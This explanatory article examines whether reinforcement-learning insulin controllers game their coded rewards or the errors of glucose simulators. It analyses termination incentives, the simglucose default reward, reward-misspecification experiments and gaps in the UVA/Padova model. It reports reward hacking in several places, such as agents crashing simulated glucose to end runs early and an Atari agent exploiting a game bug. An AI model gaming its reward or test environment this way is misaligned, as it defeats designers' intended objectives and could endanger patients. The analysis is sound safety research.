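# Do reinforcement-learning insulin controllers exploit flaws in glucose simulators?

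## Insulin dosing, virtual patients and reinforcement learning

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. People with the disease must take insulin every day for life, by injection or pump. Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on devices that automate some of the dosing. More recently, researchers have tried to replace dosing rules written by engineers with rules that a computer program learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program's errors could harm a real patient, so it practises on simulated ones.

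### Too much insulin and too little

Blood glucose is usually expressed in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the typical aim is to keep it between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The share of time a person's glucose is within these limits is called the time in range.

An overdose of insulin causes harm within hours. Low glucose, or hypoglycemia, causes drowsiness, shakiness and confusion, and at worst seizures, coma or death (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*). Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, simulated a pump that jams at its top rate, 150 units of insulin an hour, in three virtual patients who start at a steady 110 mg/dL. A patient very sensitive to insulin fell to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes, while one with very low sensitivity took more than two hours. That is an extreme case,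 but even in an ordinary overdose, insulin can't be removed once it is under the skin, so the remedy is to eat sugar and wait.

Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycemia), which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A complete lack of insulin is an emergency, but a modest underdose is not. The long-term harm is the reason to control glucose tightly. The large Diabetes Control and Complications Trial showed that better glucose control prevents or delays these complications. According to *In silico testing of glucose controllers methodology and sample application*, a thesis on simulated testing, they are the main causes of illness and death in type 1 diabetes.

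### The closed loop and its usual controllers

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes. Its readings are noisy and lag behind blood glucose. In a closed loop, often called an artificial pancreas, an algorithm uses these readings to set the dose an insulin pump delivers.

Learned controllers are often compared with three kinds of conventional controller. The basal-bolus rule copies what a careful patient does by hand. It delivers a steady background flow of insulin (basal) and a larger single dose (a bolus) at each meal. The bolus equals the grams of carbohydrate divided by a personal ratio, with a correction if glucose is off target. Someone who needs one unit per 10 grams, and one more per 40 mg/dL above target, would take seven units for a 60-gram meal that starts 40 mg/dL too high. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller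 adds up three terms, which are based on how far glucose is from target now, the error accumulated over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose, picks the series of doses with the best forecast, delivers only the first, and then repeats the calculation.

Commercial systems use the last two. Medtronic built its system on PID, and Tandem built Control-IQ on model-predictive control. Both are hybrids, meaning that the user still has to announce meals to the controller. A controller has to infer unannounced meals from the rise in glucose, by which time the insulin is already late. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) hoped that a learned controller could infer meals well enough that patients would not have to announce them.

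Conventional controllers also rely on simulation. Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (2008), derived their controller from a simplified version of the model that generated their 100 test patients. An error in that model could make their controller look better than it is. But they tuned only one weight per patient, while a neural network has many thousands, so it has far more capacity to fit the simulation's peculiarities.

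### Dosing as a reinforcement-learning task

A reinforcement-learning program, or agent, works in steps. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), outputs an action, and gets back a number, the coded reward. In the set-up of Fox and colleagues a step lasts five minutes, the action is the amount of insulin the pump delivers in that time, and the coded reward is a score for the patient's glucose. The rule that turns observations into doses is the policy, here a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of

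r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Fox and colleagues set γ to 0.99. With five-minute steps, a reward then loses half its weight in a little under six hours, roughly the time it takes to deal with a meal. Damage that takes years to develop enters the sum only because high glucose scores badly at the moment it occurs.

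Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains one network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given dose in a given situation, and a second to favor doses with high estimates. It also rewards some randomness in the doses so that the agent keeps exploring. The first network learns its estimates from the simulated patient's responses to insulin. If those responses are wrong, the estimates are wrong in the same way, and more training in the same simulator does not correct them.

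The controller practices in episodes, which are simulated stretches of a patient's life that end after a set time or when glucose leaves a permitted range. The programmer chooses the range, and choices differ a lot. Fox and colleagues let glucose run anywhere from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) describes software that by default started every episode at 150 mg/dL and stopped it below 70 or above 350. Its own experiments used an upper limit of 200 instead of 350 and ran without the simulated sensor noise.

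Fox and colleagues trained a separate controller for each virtual patient over 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, or about 16 years of dosing one person. The need for this much training is the practical reason the field depends on simulators.

The task is hard because the agent cannot see most of the patient's state. Researchers call this a partially observable problem. In the simulator that Fox and colleagues used, 13 numbers describe the body at any moment, including the glucose in the stomach, gut, blood and tissues, and the insulin not yet absorbed from under the skin. The CGM gives a noisy reading of only one quantity, the glucose near the sensor. A reading of 150 could come from a patient who has just eaten and still has most of the meal in the stomach, or from one whose large bolus has not yet taken effect. The first patient needs insulin, while the second needs none and may need sugar.

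The usual workaround is to give the agent some history. Fox and colleagues supplied the past four hours of readings and doses, 48 of each, and used a network that handles sequences. Viroonluecha and colleagues supplied only the latest reading but let 30 to 60 minutes pass between decisions, so that each reading had time to reflect the previous dose. In both cases the policy has to infer the hidden state from regularities that the simulator creates in the data.

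### The Magni risk score

Fox and colleagues built their coded reward on a formula known as the Magni risk, which turns a glucose value b, in mg/dL, into a danger score:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The coded reward is the negative of this score. The score is 25 at 70 mg/dL, 2.85 at 110 and 25 again at 280, and it reaches zero near 139. So a fall of about 70 mg/dL below the zero point is penalized as much as a rise of about 140 above it. The imbalance grows further out: 50 mg/dL, which is dangerous, scores about 56, the same as 400. A controller that keeps this score down will favor avoiding lows, even if that means allowing a fair amount of high glucose. The zero point is also a bit higher than clinicians aim for. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report an average target of around 120 in their own closed-loop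 trials.

Fox and colleagues' paper misprints the formula, with a bracket out of place and 3.35506 as the first constant. As printed, the formula gives more than 500 at 70 mg/dL and still more at 280, although the paper puts both values at 25. The version above gives 25 at both. It also matches the formula in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) and the code published as *Offline RL for Safer Glucose Control*.

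### The UVA/Padova simulator and what the FDA accepted

Most of this work uses virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built to test artificial-pancreas algorithms before trying them on people. The simulator combines a model of how glucose and insulin move through the body with models of CGM errors and the pump. A virtual patient is one set of values for the body model's parameters. The 2008 version, S2008, has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. To make the adults, the developers started from measurements of 204 people without diabetes and adjusted the averages to resemble type 1 diabetes. By 2014, Dalla Man and colleagues counted 32 academic groups that had used S2008 and 63 journal papers with results from it. S2013 and S2018 are later versions.

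The simulator owes much of its standing to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in January 2008 accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. Three months later the agency allowed a human trial of such a controller based on simulation alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large simulated population covers the differences between patients better than a small animal study and takes a fraction of the time. They could also run tests, like the jammed pump, that nobody would run on a living subject.

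Papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Fox and colleagues, tend to call the simulator "FDA-approved". Its developers had warned against the phrase in 2009, saying that the FDA had accepted the simulator only for certain types of preclinical experiment. They also said that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation comes before clinical trials and cannot replace them.

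The FDA's acceptance is even narrower than "closed-loop controllers" suggests. Dalla Man and colleagues, several of whom built the simulator, write that the FDA accepted S2008 and S2013 only for certain insulin treatments and only for a single-meal scenario. They add that users can simulate several meals in a row, but that the results would not be realistic because the virtual body does not change from one meal to the next. Fox and colleagues' test runs last ten days, so they extend well beyond a single meal.

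The FDA also considered the simulator for a different use than training. Kovatchev and colleagues described it as a screening tool, used to reject controllers that engineers had designed if they proved unstable or dangerous. A simulator can be good enough for screening and still be poor for training. An unrealistic detail affects screening only if a controller happens to encounter it. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, tries dose after dose over years of simulated time and keeps whatever scores well, so it may find any unrealistic detail that raises the score.

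### simglucose and the Hovorka model

Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly use Xie's *Simglucose* (2018), a free Python program, rather than the original MATLAB software. It reproduces S2008 with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. It follows a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, so a researcher can connect an off-the-shelf agent, choose a patient, and get a CGM reading and a reward at every step. It includes random meal schedules, a basal-bolus and a PID controller for comparison, and a default reward equal to the drop in a glucose risk index since the previous step, which users can replace with their own. Fox and colleagues used it, as did Viroonluecha and colleagues. More recently, *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its test case from 288 simulated weeks of a single simglucose adult.

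Its home page also describes the simulator it copies as FDA-approved. The agency's 2008 decision, whether or not "approval" is the right word for it, applied to the original system with its 300 patients. This rewrite appeared ten years later.

The other common simulator is based on the Hovorka model, a set of equations for glucose and insulin that Roman Hovorka and colleagues published in 2004. A later simulation environment from the same line of work added models of the sensor and the pump and included 18 synthetic patients. Its developers compared its predictions with a clinical study of overnight closed-loop control in young people, and it reproduced the results for the group as a whole. Some researchers have also trained reinforcement-learning agents on the Hovorka model. Its equations differ from those of UVA/Padova, so a policy trained in simglucose can be tested on it to see whether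 the policy works on a different model.

Most studies train and test a controller in the same simulator. Fox and colleagues tested theirs on random seeds they had not used in training. A random seed is a number that fixes the simulation's random meals and sensor noise, so testing on new seeds guards against a policy that has merely fitted particular days. But the simulated patient, the kind of sensor and the sort of routine stay the same, and any error in them affects the test in the same way as the training. This leaves open whether reinforcement-learning controllers learn dosing strategies that work only because the simulator omits or idealizes something, such as exercise, irregular meals or a faulty sensor, and that would serve a real patient worse.

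## How gaming the simulator differs from gaming the reward

A controller can score well in training and still be bad for patients for two reasons. The simulated patient may respond to insulin in ways that a real one doesn't, or the coded reward may favor something the designers never wanted. The two failures need different tests and remedies.

### Four scores for one policy

J(π; P, R) is the expected discounted sum of rewards that a policy π collects under dynamics P and reward function R. P describes how the body, the sensor, the pump and the daily routine determine what happens next, and R turns what happens into a number. The dynamics can be the simulator's or a real patient's, and the reward can be the coded one or the intended objective, so each policy has four values of J.

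| | Coded reward | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated patient** | J(π; sim, coded), the score that training raises | J(π; sim, intended), the same simulated days judged by what the designers want |
| **Real patient** | J(π; real, coded), the coded reward computed from a patient's glucose record | J(π; real, intended), how well the patient actually fares |

The top row compares different rewards on the same simulated patient, so a policy that gains on the left and loses on the right has gamed the reward. The right-hand column keeps the objective the same but changes the patient, so a policy that gains at the top and loses at the bottom has gamed the simulator. If the coded reward depends only on glucose, a researcher can also compute the bottom-left score from a real sensor record. A large drop from the simulated score suggests a problem with the simulator's dynamics, whatever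 the merits of the reward.

"Gains" and "loses" need a standard of comparison. Almost any controller will do worse in people than in simulation, because people exercise, fall ill and misjudge their meals, and a basal-bolus rule suffers from all that as well. A drop alone therefore proves little. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, solve the matching problem for rewards by comparing with a base policy, some reasonable controller that already exists. In their definition, reward hacking (their name for reward gaming) occurs when a policy optimized for the coded reward ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. The same device works for the simulator. With π₀ as the base policy, the sign of simulator gaming is a reversal:

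J(π; sim, intended) > J(π₀; sim, intended), but J(π; real, intended) < J(π₀; real, intended)

In practice nobody has written down the intended objective in full, so researchers use stand-ins such as time in range and time below range.

A policy can commit both failures at once. For example, a learned controller might let glucose dip at night because the coded reward barely penalizes dips, and also give a very large dose at the first sign of a rise, which works only because virtual patients eat so regularly. Removing the first habit would improve performance on the intended objective in both the simulator and people, whereas removing the second would worsen it in the simulator and improve it in people. Scores for the whole policy can hide the second habit. If the nightly dips make the controller score below the basal-bolus rule even in simulation, the scores won't show a controller that beats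 the rule in simulation but loses to it in people.

### When ending the run pays

Fox and colleagues ran into a reward problem near the boundary between gaming the reward and gaming the simulator. The reward in their code is the negative of the Magni risk, so it is never above zero, and each further step can only lower the total. The highest-scoring strategy may therefore be to end the run as fast as possible by pushing glucose outside the permitted range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL.

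With their settings, a virtual patient stuck at 240 mg/dL scores about −15.3 per step, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to about −1,530 over an endless run. If insulin instead lowers the patient's glucose by 5 mg/dL per step until it falls just below 10, the last three steps score between −200 and −400 each, but the total is only about −1,240 because the run then ends. An agent that has only learned to leave glucose at 240 would therefore score higher by driving it down until the run ends. An agent that keeps the average risk at 5 would lose only 500 by continuing, so ending the run this way would make its score much worse. The incentive is strongest early in training, when control is poor.

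Their main fix was a penalty of 100,000 for leaving the range, which is more than an agent can lose by staying inside it. Even an agent that kept glucose just above 10 forever would lose only about 40,000. In tests on six virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs that failed catastrophically, with glucose falling below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%. The drop is consistent with agents having left the range to avoid further losses, but it doesn't prove that they did, because such a large penalty also pushes agents to avoid accidental failures.

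Fox and colleagues used a different fix when they adapted a trained network to a new patient. They dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward, so each step earns a positive reward while glucose is between roughly 36 and 570 mg/dL. Adding a constant can change which policy scores best here because the policy can shorten the run. It would have no such effect if all runs had the same length.

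UMass' *Example*, a tutorial on safe reinforcement learning for diabetes treatment, also has a main reward that never exceeds zero and stops a run when glucose goes below 36 or above 350 mg/dL. This combination creates the same incentive unless something else in the training counters it.

Whether this is reward gaming or simulator gaming is debatable, because the rule that ends a run belongs to the environment, not the reward formula. Mathematically, an ended run is the same as a state that the patient never leaves and that always scores zero, which is also the score for perfect glucose. A designer can remove the incentive to end runs by changing the reward and keeping the dynamics, as Fox and colleagues did, or by keeping the reward and letting the simulation continue below 10 mg/dL, where the Magni formula gives very poor scores.

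*Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes this confusion in general terms. Users choose a reward based on their beliefs about the agent and its environment, and if those beliefs are wrong, the reward can produce behavior they did not expect. For example, a reward of negative risk looks harmless to someone who assumes the patient's life continues after the crash.

Under the definitions above, this is still reward gaming, made possible by the termination rule. A fall to 10 mg/dL is disastrous on the intended objective inside the simulator. Anyone who checks time below range in the simulated record will see it, whereas a policy that had gamed the simulator would pass that check.

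### A low that costs nothing

The default reward in Xie's simglucose, which is the drop in risk since the previous step, has a different flaw. A controller no longer gains by crashing the patient's glucose to end the run, because the final rise in risk counts in full.

Write ρ(t) for the risk at step t. Over a run of T steps, without discounting, the rewards add up to

[ρ(0) − ρ(1)] + [ρ(1) − ρ(2)] + … + [ρ(T−1) − ρ(T)] = ρ(0) − ρ(T)

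Every risk value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A patient who drops from 110 mg/dL to 50 for half an hour and then returns to 110 gets the same total as one who stays at 110 throughout. The low doesn't reduce the total as long as glucose recovers before the run ends.

Discounting restores part of the penalty, because the loss on the way down comes earlier than the gain on the way up and so weighs more. Collecting the terms gives

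ρ(0) − (1 − γ) × [ρ(1) + γρ(2) + … + γ^(T−2) ρ(T−1)] − γ^(T−1) ρ(T)

In an endless run, the last term approaches zero, leaving the starting risk minus, at γ = 0.99, one hundredth of the discounted total risk. Apart from the scale, that is the reward Fox and colleagues used before they added the penalty. If both used the same risk formula, the two rewards would rank policies identically, and the flaw would disappear.

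The weighting is different when runs stop. Xie's own training example uses γ = 0.99 and runs of at most 100 steps, so the final risk counts 99 times as much as the one just before it. If Magni scores stand in for the package's risk index and each step lasts five minutes, spending the first half hour at 50 mg/dL instead of 110 lowers the discounted total reward by about 3 points, while a single final reading of 50 lowers it by about 20. How much this distorts learning depends on the algorithm. Some treat the cut-off as the end of the task, and others estimate the reward that would have followed, which brings them closer to the endless case.

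The flaw in the reward would exist even if the simulated body were perfect, so a policy that tolerated brief lows because of it would be gaming the reward. The policy would also be gaming the simulator if virtual patients recovered from lows more reliably than people do. The algebra shows only that the incentive exists, and a trained controller may not act on it. Xie kept the same default reward in release 0.2.11, so anyone who installs that version still gets it unless they supply their own.

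### Two experiments with opposite true rewards

Fox and colleagues noticed that their reward also fails to penalize insulin use. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this flaw experimentally in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings (highway traffic, a COVID outbreak, an Atari game and glucose control) and asked whether more capable agents exploit the flaws more. They varied capability mainly by training neural networks of very different sizes.

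The glucose experiment used the environment from Fox and colleagues. The coded reward was a measure of glycemic risk, which reflects how likely the patient is to have an acute episode of low glucose. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment to the patient, with an emergency visit for hypoglycemia at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, though a table in the paper conflicts with the text and lists the objective as minimizing health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycemia but gave more insulin, and by this calculation their treatment cost more. This change was gradual, whereas in the traffic experiment, networks above a certain size abruptly switched to stopping cars on an on-ramp.

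At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, nearly three months' supply for someone who uses 50 units a day. The larger networks must have used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented. They gave better treatment by the health measures that the rest of this field uses, and they count as gaming the reward only because Pan and colleagues stipulated that the patient's bill was what mattered. That is a legitimate objective for someone who struggles to afford insulin, but the result is not evidence that the controllers worsened anyone's glucose control.

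Laidlaw and colleagues reused the glucose setting with the roles reversed. Their true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and their coded reward gives priority to saving money on insulin. The base policy is a network trained to imitate a PID controller. They trained each variant five times and reported the median true reward, in thousands, where closer to zero is healthier:

| How the policy was trained | True (health) reward |
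|---|---|
| Base policy, imitating PID | −72.6 |
| On the insulin-cost reward alone | −599.0 |
| On the insulin-cost reward, with a penalty for choosing different doses from the base policy | −73.4 |
| On the insulin-cost reward, with a penalty for reaching different situations and doses from the base policy | −47.6 |
| On the health reward directly | −43.4 |

The policy trained on insulin cost alone did about eight times worse than the imitation of PID. In the first penalized version, the penalty compares doses moment by moment, so a slightly smaller dose adds little to it each time. Over many hours, these small cuts push glucose far outside the healthy range. The second penalty also counts the glucose levels that the patient reaches, so it increases as glucose drifts. It closed most of the gap between the base policy and direct training on health.

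Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their settings to make reward gaming occur when no penalty was applied, so their experiment shows that gaming can happen, but not how often it does. They also report each penalty at the strength that performed best on the true reward. A designer who had only a flawed reward could not choose the strength this way.

Neither experiment can reveal simulator gaming, because both fill in only the top row of the four-way table. The policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on health can't game its reward, because the coded reward and the true reward are the same. It easily beats the imitation of PID, but part of its lead might come from doses that virtual patients tolerate and real patients would not. The results above would be the same whether the simulator was perfect or badly wrong about how long insulin keeps working, because no real patient enters the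 calculation.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy, but they assume that both policies face the same fixed dynamics. Staying close to a controller with a good record in people might well reduce simulator gaming too, since it keeps the agent away from strange regions of the simulator, but they neither prove nor test this.

### Model exploitation, and whether it is only overfitting

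Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, researchers call this failure model exploitation or simulator exploitation. The mechanism is easiest to see in model-based reinforcement learning, where the program first learns a model of the environment and then searches for actions that score well in it. The search favors actions whose scores are too high. Suppose that 100 dosing strategies are equally good for patients, and that the simulator's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the strategy with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is. An agent that trains for years of simulated time tries far more than 100 strategies.

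Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* calls simulator exploitation "a dual of over-optimization". Its author had trained a model-based agent to run with a simulated body called half-cheetah, and the strange result was included in DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples. The essay also draws on questions from DeepMind's safety team that match this distinction: how to capture a task in a reward function, and how to avoid mistaken assumptions about the domain or keep agents from gaming them.

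The essay expresses little concern about robots, arguing that the difference between simulation and reality blocks the most exploitative behavior. This is less reassuring for insulin, because by the time a dosing trick fails, the insulin is already under the patient's skin, whereas a robot's failed trick may only break the robot.

Pan and colleagues found an exploit of this type in an Atari game where the agent flies a plane along a river. They rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game keeps running, so they collected a high reward without flying. The bottom row of the table applies to insulin because there is a real patient outside the simulator, whereas this game has no real plane that would behave differently.

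A skeptic might object that simulator gaming is just overfitting under a new name. In both cases a policy does well where it trained and badly elsewhere. But overfitting in the usual sense means fitting the accidents of a particular sample, such as the meals and sensor noise of the training days. For a fixed objective, the total gap splits into two parts:

(score on training days − score on new simulated days) + (score on new simulated days − score in patients)

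The first part is overfitting, which new random seeds reveal and more varied training reduces. When Fox and colleagues tested seven difficult virtual patients, 2.05% of test runs ended in catastrophic failure if every training run had reused the same seed, compared with 0.15% if the seed had changed each time. One virtual adult accounted for much of the difference. The second part comes from the simulator's errors, which remain when the seed changes. Longer training can increase this part by giving the agent more time to find those errors.

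Testing on new virtual patients is a stronger check than testing on new seeds, but it has the same limit. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies that met their safety constraints in training often broke them on patients they had not trained on. Using a learned model of the patient to filter out unsafe doses restored much of the safety. All of these patients came from a single simulator, so the failures show that the policies depended too much on their training patients, but not whether they also relied on errors common to all the virtual patients. A policy that passed on every new patient could still rely on such errors.

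The objection is right in one sense. The simulator is one sample from all the simulators that people could have built, and a policy that exploits its errors has overfitted to that sample. A held-out test for this overfitting would use a different simulator or a real patient.

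## What the simulator's documentation says it leaves out

An error shared by every virtual patient must come from the equations, the simulated devices or the daily routine. The UVA/Padova simulator's equations are published, so anyone can check which influences on glucose they omit. If an influence is missing, a controller could learn a dosing habit that fails in people, though the omission alone doesn't show that any controller has. The dosing habits suggested below are inferences from the equations and the software's home page.

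### From the stomach to the sensor

*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) describes the 13 quantities that S2008 tracks. The model represents a meal only by its grams of carbohydrate, so a glass of juice and a plate of lasagna with 60 grams each raise glucose along the same curve. The carbohydrate passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through the gut. The stomach empties fast when it is full, slows down midway and speeds up again when it is almost empty.

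Absorbed glucose enters a compartment that represents the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly. Glucose moves back and forth between this compartment and a second one for slower tissues, mainly muscle and fat. The brain and red blood cells take up glucose from the blood compartment at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove some once glucose passes a threshold.

Insulin starts under the skin, in one compartment for clumped molecules and another for single molecules, then moves between the blood and the liver. Three more quantities represent the delay in its effects, two for the liver and one for muscle and fat. The last of the 13 quantities is the glucose in the fluid around the sensor, which lags behind blood glucose.

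Two equations matter most to a dosing controller. The first gives the glucose that the liver releases:

liver output = kp1 − kp2 × Gp − kp3 × XL

Gp is the amount of glucose in the blood compartment, and XL is the insulin concentration after two successive delays. Each delay averages 1/ki minutes, so insulin's effect on the liver lags by about 2/ki minutes. The constant kp1 is what the liver's glucose output would be with no glucose or insulin in the blood, and kp2 and kp3 set how strongly glucose and insulin, respectively, reduce that output.

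The second equation gives the glucose that muscle and fat take up under the influence of insulin:

uptake = (Vm0 + Vmx × X) × Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

Gt is the glucose in the slower tissues. X is insulin action, a lagging measure of how far insulin is above its resting level. The bracket is the maximum rate of uptake, which is Vm0 at resting insulin and rises by Vmx per unit of X. The fraction reduces that maximum when glucose is scarce and equals one half when Gt equals Km0.

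With insulin held constant, both equations slow a fall in glucose. The liver releases more glucose as Gp falls, and muscle and fat take up less as Gt falls. Neither equation makes insulin stronger when glucose is low.

### Low glucose in S2008 and S2013

Dalla Man and colleagues cite experiments in which insulin's effect on patients with type 1 diabetes increased as their glucose fell, and they concede that the S2008 uptake equation describes low glucose poorly. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, S2008 was revised in 2013 because it underestimated hypoglycemia.

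S2013 replaces X in the uptake equation with

X × (1 + r1 × risk)

where r1 is a constant for each patient and the risk term is zero whenever glucose is at or above the patient's resting level. Summaries of S2013 usually describe a boost to insulin below 60 mg/dL. In the equation, though, the boost starts as soon as glucose falls below the resting level, which averages about 120 mg/dL in S2013's virtual patients, and reaches its maximum at 60.

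 A typical virtual patient therefore already gets some extra insulin action at 90 mg/dL, well inside the normal range.

The evidence for this change is weaker than its inclusion in the simulator suggests. The developers had data from 32 patients whose glucose a clinical team had lowered by 1 mg/dL per minute until it reached 50 mg/dL. They fitted a model to each patient's readings down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. They expected the predictions to fall below the measured glucose because the model had no hormonal defense against lows, and the predictions did. But a model that overestimated insulin's effect would have erred in the same direction. The developers also had to use a much simpler model than the simulator's, because the experiment had not traced where the glucose went.

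S2013 also added glucagon, a hormone missing from the earlier version. Glucagon counters low glucose by making the liver release glucose, and S2013 models it with a delayed term in the liver equation. Virtual patients secrete more glucagon when glucose is low or falling, and less the longer they have had diabetes. Visentin notes that the data for this part came from people without diabetes who had been injected with insulin.

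The two additions have opposite effects on lows. Without the stronger insulin action, lows in S2008 are too mild, while without glucagon they are too hard to recover from, at least for patients who still secrete some. If S2008 underestimated hypoglycemia overall, the missing insulin action probably matters more. That could reward a large meal bolus that flattens the peak but then sends glucose too low, because the drop is shallower in the simulator than it would be in a patient. A policy that kept glucose low all day would gain less, because the Magni score already penalizes 90 mg/dL at about 10 points a step.

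The virtual patients changed in 2013 as well. The average S2008 adult needs one unit of insulin per 10.5 grams of carbohydrate, and the average S2013 adult needs one per 15.9 grams. For a 50-gram meal, the S2008 adult needs 4.8 units, about 50% more than the 3.1 units the S2013 adult needs. The developers changed the population, the body model and the way they calculate the ratio, so the difference has no single cause.

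Resting glucose also changed, from about 143 mg/dL in S2008 adults to about 120 in S2013 adults. The Magni score is zero near 143 mg/dL, so a fasting adult on the right basal rate scores almost perfectly in S2008 (about 0.05) but about 1.1 in S2013. This probably does little harm, since it favors keeping glucose slightly high.

Dalla Man and colleagues also began to screen the virtual patients. S2008 drew their parameters at random, which could produce physiologically impossible patients, and a controller trained on only one of these could learn to treat a body that could not exist. S2013 rejects extreme combinations of parameters, along with any patient whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dL or less without insulin.

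Xie's simglucose follows S2008, so it has neither the stronger insulin action nor the glucagon response. Its release notes list a PID controller, interface changes and bug fixes, but no update to the body model. Simglucose is still practical for researchers because, as *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains, the proprietary version confines algorithms to a block inside Matlab's Simulink program, whereas most reinforcement-learning software runs in Python. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) used the older body model, testing its learned controller on 20 simglucose patients.

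### One meal, one day, 288 weeks

The single-meal limit that the developers stressed in 2014 comes from the original data, which were collected from people eating one meal in a laboratory. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote in 2009 that insulin sensitivity could in principle vary over the day, but that they left this out because nobody had measured it well enough.

As a result, a virtual patient responds the same way to a 60-gram breakfast and a 60-gram dinner if glucose and insulin start at the same levels. The simulated body never changes, so this is also true on every later day. At three meals a day, Fox and colleagues' 6,000 training days would include 18,000 meals, and the 288-week test case mentioned earlier would include about 6,000.

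Visentin's thesis describes how insulin sensitivity can change over the day, which a simulator with constant sensitivity leaves out. In a study, 20 patients ate identical 50-gram meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner while researchers traced the glucose. Insulin worked less well at breakfast on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. Individuals varied so much that Visentin sorted them into seven daily patterns and assigned one to each virtual patient. The frequencies of these patterns are rough because each is based on fewer than three people on average.

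This work led to S2018. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, report that the new version reproduces how glucose varies over a day, including a rise during the night. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026), which calls the same version S2017, adds that it has several insulin absorption profiles and a model of sensor errors. As the 2018 title indicates, the developers extended the simulator's validity to one day, so a ten-day test goes beyond that even in the newest of the three versions.

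The improvements have been slow to reach users. In *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*, Olçomendy, Cassany and colleagues (2022) used what was then the latest commercial release, whose equations date from 2014. They acknowledged that constant insulin sensitivity can limit the significance of simulations with several meals, but they kept it constant because they didn't want to alter a model that the FDA had approved. That approval covered only one meal, so it did not address the multi-meal problem.

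Other studies add the variation by hand. For 14-day simulations, *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* made insulin sensitivity rise and fall by up to 30% over 24 hours, and changed the speed of insulin absorption by up to 30% and of meal absorption by up to 10% at each meal. These round numbers were chosen to make the test harder and are useful for that, but they don't make the simulator a validated model of a two-week period.

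If a simulated patient's insulin sensitivity never changes, training could reward dosing without a safety margin. The agent can learn the effect of each dose precisely and give nearly the largest one that avoids low blood glucose. A real patient whose sensitivity is 30% higher that evening would then go low. This variation also affects the basal-bolus rule, so the behavior counts as simulator gaming only if the learned policy leaves so little margin that it does worse than the rule in people.

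### Only food and insulin

The S2008 equations take two external inputs, carbohydrate and insulin. S2013 adds injected glucagon for pumps that deliver both hormones. Nothing else that happens to a patient affects the calculation.

The clearest omission is exercise, which makes muscles take up more glucose and strengthens insulin's effect for hours afterwards. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator does not model this. Its test instead used 99 virtual patients created by Resalat and colleagues, who combined Hovorka's glucose equations with a separate exercise model and drew on data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes. In S2008, a controller can safely leave a lot of insulin active through the afternoon because the virtual patients never exercise.

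The simulator also leaves out illness and stress. Both raise glucose partly through hormones such as cortisol and epinephrine, whose effects Visentin calls modest next to those of insulin and glucagon. This simplification is reasonable for simulating a healthy volunteer eating one test meal, but less reasonable for testing a controller that someone will wear through a week of flu.

The pump model covers the step-by-step delivery of insulin and its slow passage into the blood, but not a blocked or leaking infusion set, the thin tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin. The developers deliberately set up the jammed-pump test described earlier. Such failures do not occur by chance during a simulated week, so every unit the controller orders reaches the body.

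Because of these omissions, when a virtual patient's glucose keeps rising despite the usual insulin, the cause is almost always food. An agent that must detect unannounced meals will learn to treat such a rise as a meal and give a bolus, and the simulator never penalizes that assumption. In a person, the same rise could come from an infection, stress or a blocked tube. An infection may also require more insulin, but not in the amount or at the speed a meal does. If the tube is partially blocked, the controller may order dose after dose, and some of that insulin may arrive late and all at once.

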